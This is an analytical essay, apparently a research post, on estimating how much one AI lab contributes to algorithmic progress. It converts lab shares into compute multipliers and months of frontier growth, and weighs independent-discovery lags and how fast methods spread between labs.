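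Steven Byrnes is more sceptical about algorithmic progress in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He credits the Transformer with a huge gain and accepts that DeepMind's correction to the balance between model size and data mattered. Beyond those two, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have totalled less than 10x, or roughly 1.3x a year. He allows up to 3x for mixture of experts, less than 1.5x for five smaller changes together, and another 2x for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues didn't cover. Byrnes has never trained a language model and wrote the analysis quickly. He first guessed a total of 3–5x, then raised his estimate after readers objected.

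Byrnes attributes the faster rate found by Ho and colleagues mostly to scale-dependence. Their method counts the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM as new algorithmic progress each year.

Byrnes has a different objection to Amodei's 4x a year. Over seven years it would compound to about 16,000x, far more than Byrnes can account for. Amodei offered 4x only as the current rate and thought progress had sped up, but Byrnes doubts that this explains the difference. He suspects double counting. Suppose a lab buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them cuts utilisation from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%, the lab might record a compute multiplier of 1.5x. Anyone who multiplies this by the lab's growth in compute counts the same gain twice.

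Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, roughly 600x less than the $43,000 or so it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests that the reduction might be 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from better data, 5x from learning algorithms and 2.5x from tuning the software to the hardware. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100x, or 1.9x a year, and better data accounts for 45% of it on a log scale. The split is a plausible guess, since nobody has trained nanochat on GPT-2's data to check it.

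The definition of A already includes data, so moving progress from algorithms to data doesn't change A, but it does change who deserves the credit, because suppliers sell some of that data to several labs. Scale-dependence is a bigger problem. If part of this year's measured progress comes from running the Transformer at a larger scale, a lab that made 10% of this year's discoveries shouldn't get 10% of that part. Tadepalli calculates from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results that gains independent of scale came to only 2.6x from 2012 to 2023, or 1.09x a year. That rate is too low for A as a whole, because the experiments didn't test data or post-training, but it shows how small a lab's contribution might be if most measured progress comes from scaling old ideas.

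### From a share to a multiplier

With A and s chosen, the lab's gross multiplier M over T years is given by:

ln M = s × T × ln A

The lab's compute multiplier is M = A^(s × T), or equivalently ln M = s × T × ln A, where A is the field's annual algorithmic progress multiplier, s is the lab's share of that progress, and T is the time in years. For a lab with a 10% share over one year, A = 3 gives ln M = 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.11, so M is 1.12x. If A is 10, ln M is 0.23 and M is 1.26x.

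| Field-wide rate (A) | 5% share | 10% share | 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.04x | 1.07x | 1.15x |
| 3x | 1.06x | 1.12x | 1.25x |
| 6x | 1.09x | 1.20x | 1.43x |
| 10x | 1.12x | 1.26x | 1.58x |
| 50x | 1.22x | 1.48x | 2.19x |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of Anson Ho's 80% interval. For a lab with a 10% share, they give multipliers of 1.07x and 1.48x. The logarithm of the second is nearly six times that of the first, so uncertainty about A alone makes the answer very imprecise.

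Because the formula divides the logarithm of A among the labs, the product of their multipliers is A. At A = 3, ten equal labs get about 1.116x each, which multiply to 3x. Giving each lab a tenth of the 200% improvement, or 1.2x, would produce a total of 6.2x.

An analyst can check a multiplier measured in some other way by solving the formula for the lab's share, which is ln M / (T × ln A). The 10x estimate for early reasoning models would equal one year of the whole field's progress at A = 10, and more than two years at A = 3. The 10x and A = 3 could each be right for what they measure, because the 10x comes from only two benchmarks. But an analyst can't combine them in one account of a year's progress without giving OpenAI more than 100% of the total.

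### Choosing the share

The easiest way to estimate s is to count innovations. The inventory by Cottier and colleagues would give Google 54%, OpenAI 19% and Meta 12%, while Barnett's catalogue would give DeepSeek 14% and Anthropic 0%. But these counts don't measure how much each innovation was worth, and neither do counts of adoptions.

Weighting by measured gains instead would give Google a share of 88%. The Transformer makes up 72% of the logarithm of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 2023, and Google's later correction to the balance between model size and data makes up the rest of its share. The 88% figure leaves out data and post-training, and much of it comes from work published in 2017. It would be a poor guide to Google's share of progress this year, just as Barnett's zero is a poor guide to Anthropic's.

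Researcher headcount is a better basis for labs that publish little. The analyst divides the lab's researchers by the number in the field, assuming researchers are about equally productive everywhere. The result depends on who is counted as part of the field. Figures Tadepalli collected show OpenAI's staff growing about 2.3x a year since late 2022 and staff at AI labs together growing about 2.4x, but research and engineering staff across the wider sector growing only 23%. If a lab with 5% of the sector's researchers grew as fast as OpenAI, it would have about 9% a year later, while its share of the staff at AI labs would hardly change.

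Experiment compute may matter more than staff, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work in large models. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Whitfill and colleagues make experiment compute the only input to algorithmic progress in their main model. Labs seldom publish how much they use, but if they all divide their compute between experiments and final training runs in similar proportions, an analyst can estimate each lab's share from its training compute. However, this method gives a lab with many chips a large share even if it has few good ideas.

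The two inputs can also be combined, as economists often do, by raising each to a power that reflects its importance and multiplying the results. Whitfill and colleagues give researchers a weight of about two thirds and compute one third. Tadepalli cites the same earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill but reverses the weights. The choice may not matter much. If a lab has 10% of the field's researchers and 20% of its experiment compute, the field without it would have 90% of the researchers and 80% of the compute. These combine to 87% of the original research input under the first weighting and 83% under the second, so the lab supplies about 15%.

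### Why 15% of the research may be worth less than 15% of the progress

Labs work on many of the same problems, so some of their research duplicates what others are doing. Economists call this "stepping on toes". In Tadepalli's model, the pace of progress is proportional to research input raised to a power λ, which is between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, there is no duplication, and removing 15% of the input slows progress by 15%. If λ is 0.5, removing the same 15% slows progress by only about 8%, because 0.85^0.5 is about 0.92.

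At A = 3, that reduces the lab's one-year multiplier from 1.18x to 1.09x. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because Tadepalli's method doesn't require a value for λ. With an exponent of 0.25, progress would slow by 4%.

The gap between a field with the lab and one without it may also stop growing over longer periods. In the model used by Whitfill and colleagues, ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A field without the lab progresses more slowly at first, but its pace recovers because it has more easy ideas left. They use an estimate that a 1% increase in research input eventually makes methods about 0.95% better. On that figure, a field that always had 15% less input would end up behind by a factor of about 1.17. The share formula with s = 8% and A = 3 reaches that factor in about two years and keeps rising, so it may overstate the lab's contribution over longer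 periods if the analyst sets s by removing the lab's inputs.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley credit

The 8% is a leave-one-out credit, which is the field's progress minus what it would have been without the lab. This is a suitable measure of how much a lab contributed to the frontier, but it doesn't divide the total between labs. If five equal labs make up the field and λ is 0.5, removing any one of them slows progress by 11%. Their credits add up to only 53%, which leaves 47% of the progress unassigned.

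Leave-one-out credit can miss progress when labs make the same discovery. Suppose labs X and Y independently find a method that doubles the field's effective compute. If X had never existed, Y would still have found it, so X's leave-one-out credit is zero. Y's credit is zero for the same reason.

Shapley credit divides the whole gain among the labs. To calculate it, we imagine the labs joining the field one at a time, record how much each adds when it joins, and average over every possible order. Whichever of X and Y joins first adds the full logarithm of 2, and the other adds nothing. Each lab's average is therefore half of that logarithm, a multiplier of 1.41x, and the two multipliers multiply to 2x.

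Leave-one-out credit can also exceed the total gain. Suppose lab X's method and lab Y's method are each useless alone but together give a 4x gain. Removing either lab loses the whole gain, so each lab is credited with 4x, and their multipliers combine to 16x. Shapley credit gives each lab 2x, which combines to the actual 4x.

Epoch AI has used Shapley values to divide progress in image recognition between inputs, attributing roughly 45% to compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. Doing the same for labs would be much harder, because the analyst would need to know how far the field would have got with every possible combination of labs. Five labs have 32 combinations, and we have observed only one. The analyst therefore has to assume a rule, such as treating equal amounts of research input as interchangeable. Under that rule, five labs with equal research input would get 20%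 each.

Shapley credit is the better choice for dividing past progress fairly. It also suits a gross multiplier, from which the analyst will later subtract what other labs would have found anyway. A leave-one-out share already excludes some of these discoveries, so subtracting all of them would count some twice and understate the lab's contribution.

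## Converting a multiplier into months

A gross multiplier of 2x is hard to judge by itself. Converting it into months shows how long a gain of that size normally takes at the frontier.

Let G be the factor by which effective compute at the frontier grows each year. After t years, effective compute has grown by a factor of G^t. To find how long the frontier takes to grow by the lab's multiplier M, we set G^t equal to M, take logarithms and solve for t. Multiplying by 12 turns years into months:

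months = 12 × ln M / ln G

If M is 2 and G is 15, their natural logarithms are 0.69 and 2.71. The first is 26% of the second, so the multiplier is worth 26% of a year, or 3.1 months.

The table uses three sizes of multiplier from a remark by Amodei that Josephson quotes: frequent small ones of about 1.2x, occasional medium ones of about 2x, and rare ones of about 10x.

| Multiplier | Growth of 5x a year | Growth of 15x a year | Growth of 50x a year |
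|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.4 months | 0.8 months | 0.6 months |
| 2x | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 10x | 17.2 months | 10.2 months | 7.1 months |

Training compute alone grows about 5x a year. The other two columns add algorithmic progress of 3x and 10x a year.

### Which growth rate to use

We can express the multiplier as months of scaling by using compute growth alone (g). If training compute grows 5x a year, a 2x multiplier equals 5.2 months of that growth. This comparison is useful for someone deciding whether to spend money on researchers or on chips.

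Converting a multiplier into months using compute growth alone overstates how far behind the frontier would be without the innovation. The other labs would train with more compute and also keep improving their methods, so effective compute would grow by a factor of g × A per year. With g at 5 and A at 3, the field would make up for a missing 2x in 3.1 months, even if nobody ever found that particular method. The delay would be 5.2 months only if all other algorithmic progress stopped.

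So we should use the combined rate to convert a lab's contribution to the frontier into months. Strictly, A should exclude the lab's own work, because the field would progress more slowly without it. If the lab accounts for 10% of algorithmic progress, we can replace A with A^0.9. This raises the estimate from 3.1 months to 3.2, a negligible change compared with the other uncertainties. If the lab accounts for half of algorithmic progress, the same correction gives 3.9 months.

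A has to be a frontier rate here too. The 16x catch-up rate from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* would give combined growth of 80x a year and make a 2x multiplier look worth only 1.9 months.

### Why uncertainty about A partly cancels

If the multiplier comes from the share method, A appears twice in the calculation. A higher A gives the lab a larger multiplier, but it also means that the field makes up any given multiplier sooner. Substituting the share formula into the months formula shows both effects:

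months = 12 × s × T × ln A / (ln g + ln A)

The fraction at the end is the share of all progress that comes from better methods. At g = 5 and A = 3, it is 41%. A lab that produces 10% of algorithmic progress therefore contributes 10% of 41% of a year's progress, or about half a month.

| Field-wide rate (A) | Lab's multiplier after one year | Months under compute growth alone | Months under combined growth |
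|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.07x | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 3x | 1.12x | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 6x | 1.20x | 1.3 | 0.63 |
| 10x | 1.26x | 1.7 | 0.71 |
| 50x | 1.48x | 2.9 | 0.85 |

From the top row to the bottom, the figure for compute growth alone rises more than fivefold, from 0.52 to 2.9 months, while the figure for combined growth rises by a factor of 2.4, from 0.36 to 0.85 months. The combined figure can't exceed 1.2 months, because a lab that produces 10% of algorithmic progress can't produce more than 10% of all progress.

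This makes the large disagreement about A less important than it seems, and the share, s, now matters more. Doubling s doubles the number of months, while raising A from 3x to 10x increases it by less than half.

The cancellation doesn't happen if the multiplier comes from an ablation experiment or a regression, because A then affects only the growth rate. For a measured multiplier of 2x, raising A from 2x to 50x reduces the answer from 3.6 months to 1.5.

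### How fast is training compute growing?

The usual figure for compute growth is 5x a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives this rate for frontier language models since 2020, so compute doubles every 5.2 months. The trend covers models that were among the five largest at release. Epoch AI puts the 90% interval at 4x to 6x, so a 2x multiplier equals 4.6 to 6.0 months of compute growth. The rate is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.4x a year for AI models in general since 2010.

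However, the largest models aren't always the best. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although every earlier generation of GPT had used more than the one before. OpenAI had found that extra post-training improved a model with far less compute than extra pre-training, but hadn't yet worked out how to do this on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Under pressure from competitors, it applied the new methods to a smaller model.

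Other labs' best models showed a similar pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of less than 1.6x a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 5x a year, but some of those runs produced disappointing models. Evaluators didn't find Grok 4, for example, markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer.

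If we used 1.6x for annual compute growth (g), a 2x multiplier would equal about a year and a half of compute growth. Combined growth changes much less, provided the analyst adjusts algorithmic progress (A) to match. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho observes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If compute contributed less to that improvement, methods must have contributed more. For example, if combined growth is 15x a year, a 2x multiplier is worth 3.1 months, whether that growth comes from 5x compute growth and 3x algorithmic progress or from 1.6x and 9.4x.

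The estimates of A from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (6x) and from Whitfill and colleagues (3.5x) each depend on how much compute growth the researchers subtracted from the improvement they observed. An analyst who combines either estimate with a different figure for compute growth gets a total that doesn't match that improvement.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would return to larger runs with GPT-6, and OpenAI did. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said Astra was its largest training run ever and used more than 100,000 chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive mentioned plans to bring 400,000 online next. But chip counts aren't enough to calculate how fast training compute grew, because total compute also depends on how long the chips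 ran and how efficiently the run used them.

Few compute estimates exist for other recent closed models, and they are rough. The largest run in a July 2026 copy of Epoch AI's findings was still Grok 4, from the previous summer, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and that Claude Opus 4, released three months later, used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. On those ranges, Opus 4 could have used anywhere from half to 18 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

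In the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) uses chip specifications and expected data-centre capacity to estimate that the largest pre-training runs of 2026 use about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 was probably one of them. His estimate is 2.6 times the figure for Grok 4 about a year earlier, which would suggest that growth has slowed. However, Nesov is guessing at Mythos 5's compute, and his figure excludes post-training.

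The total computing power of each lab is better documented. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The total therefore grew about 4x a year. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers, a larger share than in 2024, so the compute left for research and training grew more slowly than the total. Even so, Epoch AI notes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that this growth roughly matches the trend in training runs, but warns that there is little data on closed models after early 2025.

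For now, 5x is a reasonable central figure, and an analyst worried about the missing data could also test 3x. Under combined growth with A at 3, using 3x instead of 5x would raise the value of a 2x multiplier from 3.1 to 3.8 months.

### Slower growth and pauses

If compute growth slows, each multiplier becomes worth more months, because the field takes longer to add enough compute to make up for losing the same innovations. There are several reasons to expect a slowdown.

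- **Chip supply.** OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates tripled in 2025. This can't continue indefinitely. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it every year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the total.
- **Length of training runs.** Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027. Removing a third of the logarithm of 5x leaves 2.9x a year.
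- **Power.** Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calculates that a data-centre campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a run of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Reaching that range from Grok 4 in five years would take growth of 1.8x to 3.6x a year. Training one model across several sites could relax this limit.
- **Money.** Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider current growth technically feasible until around 2030. But the next generation of training runs may cost $1 billion to $10 billion each, and they expect growth to slow substantially if investors don't see enough revenue.

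Nesov combines hardware limits of this kind to project pre-training runs of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031, which implies growth of about 3.9x a year until 2028 and 2.2x a year afterwards. He also expects a shortage of training text, so the added compute may improve models less than it used to.

The next table shows how slower compute growth would change the value of a 2x multiplier if A stayed at 3x.

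| Compute growth (g) | Months under compute growth alone | Months under combined growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 3x a year | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 2.2x a year | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| No growth | No finite answer | 7.6 |

The last row probably understates the effect, because A partly depends on compute growth and would fall too. Forethought calculates from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results that the efficiency of methods doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At that slower rate, with no compute growth, a 2x multiplier would be worth about 13 months. Forethought warns that this history may be a poor guide, since today's much larger scale could make possible innovations that nobody has yet explored.

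A temporary pause in training can lengthen the calendar delay without changing how many months of normal progress an innovation equals. Suppose the field would normally take 3.1 months to make up for a missing 2x innovation, but every leading lab stops all work for two months during that time. The calendar delay is then 5.1 months, although the innovation still equals 3.1 months of normal progress. The delay is shorter if researchers keep improving their methods during the pause. A pause at a single lab changes the delay only if it slows the frontier, and it may not, because rivals may overtake that lab.

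An estimate in months of progress should use the normal growth rate and leave out pauses, while an estimate of when a capability would have arrived should include them.

### When a constant rate misleads

The formula assumes smooth progress, but users see progress only when a lab releases a better model. Suppose effective compute grows 15x a year and a new frontier model comes out every six months, each with 3.9 times the effective compute of the last. A 1.2x innovation is worth 0.8 months under the formula. Without the innovation, the next model would still have most of its capabilities on release, so those would not be delayed. The few it would only just have reached with the innovation would arrive six months later, in its successor.

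The 1.2x multiplier covers 13% of the logarithmic distance between two releases, so about 13% of capabilities would arrive six months late. The average delay across all capabilities would be 0.8 months, which matches the formula. The formula is therefore good for estimating the average delay over many capabilities but poor for predicting the delay of any one.

Large innovations can also change the growth rate. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The rate for models without reasoning is 6 points a year. An innovation worth 7 points equals six months of progress at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one. The slower rate is arguably the better reference for OpenAI's work on reasoning models, because the faster one already includes the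 benefit of that work, but the faster rate makes more sense for an innovation by another lab in 2026.

The value of a scale-dependent innovation in months changes with training compute. In the earlier example with two scaling curves, the multiplier was proportional to training compute to the power of 0.1. If such an innovation is worth 3x today, it equals 8.2 months of compute growth at 5x a year. Each further year of growth raises the multiplier by a factor of 5^0.1, or 1.17, which adds 1.2 months. After five years, the multiplier would be 6.7x and the innovation would equal 14.2 months.

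The change could be much larger. Forethought imagines an innovation that gives 3x today but 100x at the scale of future models. At combined growth of 15x a year, its value would rise from 4.9 months to 20. Other gains may shrink. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering training data helps with small amounts of compute but hurts with enough of it. A lab's filtering method could be worth several months at the scale of today's models and nothing at the scale of later ones, so the estimate should state the date and the amount of training compute it applies to.

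## Subtracting what other labs would have found or copied

A lab's gross multiplier measures its whole gain, including any part that never reached the frontier and any part that other labs would soon have found. Removing both parts gives the net multiplier. The calculation is simple, but it depends on how long other labs would have taken to find the same improvements without the lab, which nobody can observe.

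### The frontier as a maximum

For this calculation, the frontier is the highest effective compute that any lab has. An innovation's immediate effect is the frontier with the innovation divided by the frontier without it.

Suppose the leading lab trains with 10^26 FLOP and a smaller lab trains with a fifth as much. The smaller lab then finds a method that triples its effective compute.

| What happens | Small lab's effective compute | Leader's effective compute | Effect on the frontier |
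|---|---|---|---|
| The small lab keeps the method secret | 6 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 1x (none) |
| It publishes, and the leader adopts the method | 6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 3x |
| It publishes, but the leader already had part of the method privately, worth 2x | 6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26, up from 2 × 10^26 | 1.5x |

A secret gain at the small lab moves the frontier only if it exceeds the fivefold gap in compute. A secret 8x gain would give the lab 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute and move the frontier by 1.6x.

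Publishing a method moves the frontier by the full 3x only if the method is new to the leader, works equally well at the leader's scale and doesn't overlap with the leader's other methods. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could use DeepSeek's published discoveries to train stronger models, but adds that they may already have made similar breakthroughs and kept them private. Amodei expected American companies to match DeepSeek's cost reductions soon through their own work. If he was right, the net multiplier of DeepSeek-V3's innovations was close to 1x.

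When the leader finds the method, the frontier rises by 3x as soon as the leader trains a model with it, whether or not the method stays secret. Removing the innovation would therefore lower the frontier by a factor of 3, but removing the whole lab would lower it by a factor of 3.75 if the runner-up has 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The extra factor of 1.25 comes from the leader's chips, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of the leader's innovations.

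### How long the difference lasts

Let D be the independent-discovery lag, the number of months other labs would have taken to find the method had the first lab never found it. Let m be the number of months the multiplier is worth at the frontier's normal rate of growth. Without the lab, the field could reach today's frontier either by making up the difference with more compute and other methods, which takes m months, or by finding the missing method, which takes D months. The delay the lab has avoided is the shorter of the two, min(D, m).

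As time passes, the others' discovery gets closer. For the capabilities the frontier reaches t months after the discovery:

delay avoided = the smaller of m and (D − t), or zero once t is greater than D

If effective compute grows 15x a year, a 3x gain equals 4.9 months of progress. If others would have found the same gain three months later, the delay avoided starts at three months and falls steadily to zero over those three months. If they would have needed a year, the delay avoided stays at 4.9 months for about seven months, then shrinks by a month every month, reaching zero at the end of the year.

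The formula assumes that the gain reaches the frontier immediately. If a small lab publishes ten months after its discovery and others would have found the method after twelve, the lab has brought the frontier forward by at most two months.

The independent-discovery lag matters even more for a lab that makes small discoveries continuously. If every discovery has the same lag, the frontier without the lab would lack only the discoveries of the last D months, because other labs would have found all the earlier ones. The share formula then becomes:

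ln(net multiplier) = s × (D / 12) × ln A

A lab that has produced 10% of algorithmic progress for ten years, with A at 3, has a gross multiplier of 3x, worth 4.9 months. If D is six months, its net multiplier is only 1.06x, worth about a week. If D is two years, it is 1.25x, worth about a month.

Some effects outlast D. An early success brings in revenue, which buys chips. If the extra money gives the frontier 10% more training compute than it would otherwise have had, that compute is worth 0.4 months for as long as the difference lasts, even after every rival has found the original method. Amodei raises the stronger possibility that a country's temporary lead could become durable because AI systems can help build better ones.

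Imitation can have lasting effects too. After DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, several Chinese labs did the same, according to Epoch AI, and Baidu cited DeepSeek when it dropped its commitment to closed models. If those labs now share methods they would otherwise have kept secret, part of the benefit is due to DeepSeek, but no compute multiplier for R1 would include it.

A discovery can also open a line of research that takes years to exploit. According to Amodei, reinforcement learning for reasoning was at such an early stage in January 2025 that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Without the first lab, the field would have started that work D months later and might have stayed behind for some time after finding the method. It would probably have caught up gradually, because it would have had more chips when it started.

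These effects are hard to measure, and some could be negative, for example if a famous result draws researchers away from something better. The analyst should estimate them separately, because extending D to cover them would hide the assumption.

### From o1 to R1

The 10x estimate for early reasoning models, which rests on two benchmarks, is worth 10.2 months at 15x annual growth. Rivals caught up much sooner than that:

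- **12 September 2024.** In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company announced o1 and released o1-preview, an early version of it.
- **20 November 2024.** DeepSeek (2024) released R1-Lite-Preview and claimed results at o1-preview's level on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH. This was ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement.
- **20 January 2025.** DeepSeek (2025) released R1, which it described as on par with o1, together with the model's weights and a technical report. This was a little over four months after the announcement.

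To estimate how many months OpenAI brought reasoning models forward, we need the time rivals would have taken without knowing that the method worked. We can't use the four-month copying lag, because that is the time a rival took once it knew.

OpenAI said in its announcement that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on a "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It also reported that o1 kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* used such statements to work out how the system might function. A rival that read OpenAI's statements knew which approach to pursue and that scaling it up would improve results, so it could skip much of the search.

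Knowing about o1 is very unlikely to have slowed DeepSeek down. Without that knowledge, DeepSeek would probably have released a model like R1 no earlier than January 2025, and possibly much later. The copying lag between o1 and R1 is therefore a rough minimum for how long DeepSeek would have taken on its own, but it doesn't set a maximum.

Even that minimum may be wrong for the field as a whole, because D depends on the fastest rival, which may not have been DeepSeek. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. It also thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag would be longer than two weeks. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI first got the method working or what its rivals had already tried.

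The table shows how much the answer depends on D. It counts the whole 10x as one gain and measures time from when OpenAI had the method working in a frontier model.

| Independent-discovery lag (D) | Delay avoided at first | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 10.2 months | 6 months | 0 | 0 |
| 24 months | 10.2 months | 10.2 months | 10.2 months | 6 months |

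There is a reasonable argument for a short lag. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes gets the right answer by itself. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that if the correct answer is among a model's 15 or so most probable guesses, training can move it to the top. The method would then have become practical for several labs at about the same time, as their base models improved. DeepSeek also produced its first reasoning model in ten weeks, so it was plausibly working on something similar before September.

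On the other hand, DeepSeek may have relied on OpenAI for more than the idea. According to Science News, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the data for R1's base model could have included outputs from OpenAI's or other companies' models, though not by design. If R1 owed its reasoning to such outputs, its release date would be poor evidence of what DeepSeek could have done alone. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggest DeepSeek's recipe is good enough without OpenAI's outputs.

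For reasoning models, a D between four months and two years seems defensible. The evidence fits the lower half of that range slightly better, but it doesn't settle the value.

### How quickly methods spread

When the leader copies a smaller lab, that lab's gain reaches the frontier, so fast copying increases the contribution of labs with few chips. The frontier does not move when rivals copy the leader.

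Epoch AI's April 2026 essay collects evidence that methods spread quickly. The best-documented case is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general outline but not its exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published the same day the team published its results.

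RoseTTAFold did not fully match AlphaFold 2, scoring 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute, but still guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient. A copying lag of seven months is right for most of the gain, and the rest took longer.

The same ambiguity appears with GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after 7 months, but that the first successful replication of GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months. The 7-month lag matters more for the frontier, because a rival can match a model without reproducing it. DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, so the lag based on publication dates would have been 19 months.

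Methods also spread when researchers gossip or change jobs, moving from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral or from universities to the richest labs. A lab can learn from a rival's products as well, through distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models, and one of them, MiniMax, may have collected 100 billion tokens. Because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, it can't show how soon the follower would have reached the same capability alone.

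Copying still takes time and compute. A published description or a rumour rarely includes every setting, so the follower has to run experiments to find out what works. It then has to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader makes further progress. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have less reason to run so many experiments if they could simply copy what they needed.

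Mertens and colleagues found in a regression that some developers use compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others, and they conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. Gaps that large would be surprising if every useful method reached every lab within a few months.

The 61x is weak evidence about copying between leading labs, though. It compares Nvidia with small developers, many of which lack the staff to use even published methods. Nvidia also made some of its small models by cutting down larger ones, which saves training compute in a way few small developers could match. The study covered too few models to test whether a company's advantage changes over time, so an advantage that shrank quickly might not show up in its averages.

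A lab can also keep a lasting lead over rivals that copy it quickly. If the lab improves its methods 3x a year and its rivals copy every improvement after six months, it always has a 1.7x advantage. At 10x a year, the advantage is 3.2x.

### How often a discovery has a substitute

Historians and sociologists have long argued over whether discoveries depend on particular people. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* defines multiple discovery as two actors reaching the same idea independently, probably drawing on some of the same earlier work. If multiple discovery is common, most values of D are small.

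The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discovery, in which several people independently find the same thing, was the rule. As the historian John Hedley Brooke summarises the argument, discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones that need explaining, and usually others would have made the same discovery if someone had not made it first. Merton took scientists' anxiety about being first as evidence, since people with no competitors would have little reason to hurry.

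Later counts are much less favourable to his view. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, economist Matt Clancy's review of the research, puts the share of papers with a simultaneous rival at around 2–3%. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects would be beaten by the time they were finished. In structural biology, where researchers normally deposit their results in a shared database before publication, more than one team worked independently on 2.9% of proteins.

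Michaël Bikard's *Idea Twins* uses openly available sources to automatically build a dataset of recent simultaneous discoveries, or "idea twins". The method looks for pairs of papers that later researchers habitually cite together, and it found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million biomedical papers. That is well under 1%, but the method misses twins that few people cite, so the dataset is more useful for studying twins than for estimating how common they are.

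Any count of published twins also misses the people who gave up when someone else published first, as Merton's argument predicts. Periods of isolation avoid this problem. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians worked partly cut off from each other, and some results stayed unknown on the other side for decades. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

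Clancy calculates that an idea with a 2–3% chance of rediscovery each year has a 54–67% chance of going unfound for 20 years. At 10% a year, that falls to 12%. He considers the higher rate more plausible for ideas that people can see will be important, because these attract many more researchers. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only after their discovery are the most likely to go unfound.

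AI labs probably have shorter lags than any of these fields, because several companies spend billions of dollars on the same problem, watch the same benchmarks and hire from the same pool of researchers. Other labs should be likely to rediscover improvements that everyone is looking for, such as a better optimizer. They could be much less likely to rediscover an odd idea that most researchers expect to fail, so a lab that pursues one successfully deserves more credit.

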